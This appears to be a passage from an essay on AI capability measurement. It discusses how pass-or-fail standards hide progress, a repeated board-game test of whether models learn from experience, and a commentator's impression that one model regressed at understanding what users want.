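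Pass-or-fail standards can hide progress completely. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, but that result doesn't show whether the best models came close or whether newer models did better than older ones.

Learning from experience is a stronger candidate for a separate ability, and *The Shape of AI* also gave it as its main example of a lasting weakness. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. By July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that the models learned from their earlier games. The test measures learning directly because it compares repeated attempts by the same model, so the result doesn't depend on how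 hard the game is to begin with. To know whether the ability is improving, researchers would have to compare how much successive models gain from practice.

A score that fell as models improved would be even harder to fit on a single scale of difficulty, provided the fall was larger than noise and the answer key was right. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes something like this in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what a user wants, a problem he had thought was solved in earlier models. His account rests on impressions rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that models can lose one ability while developers improve others.
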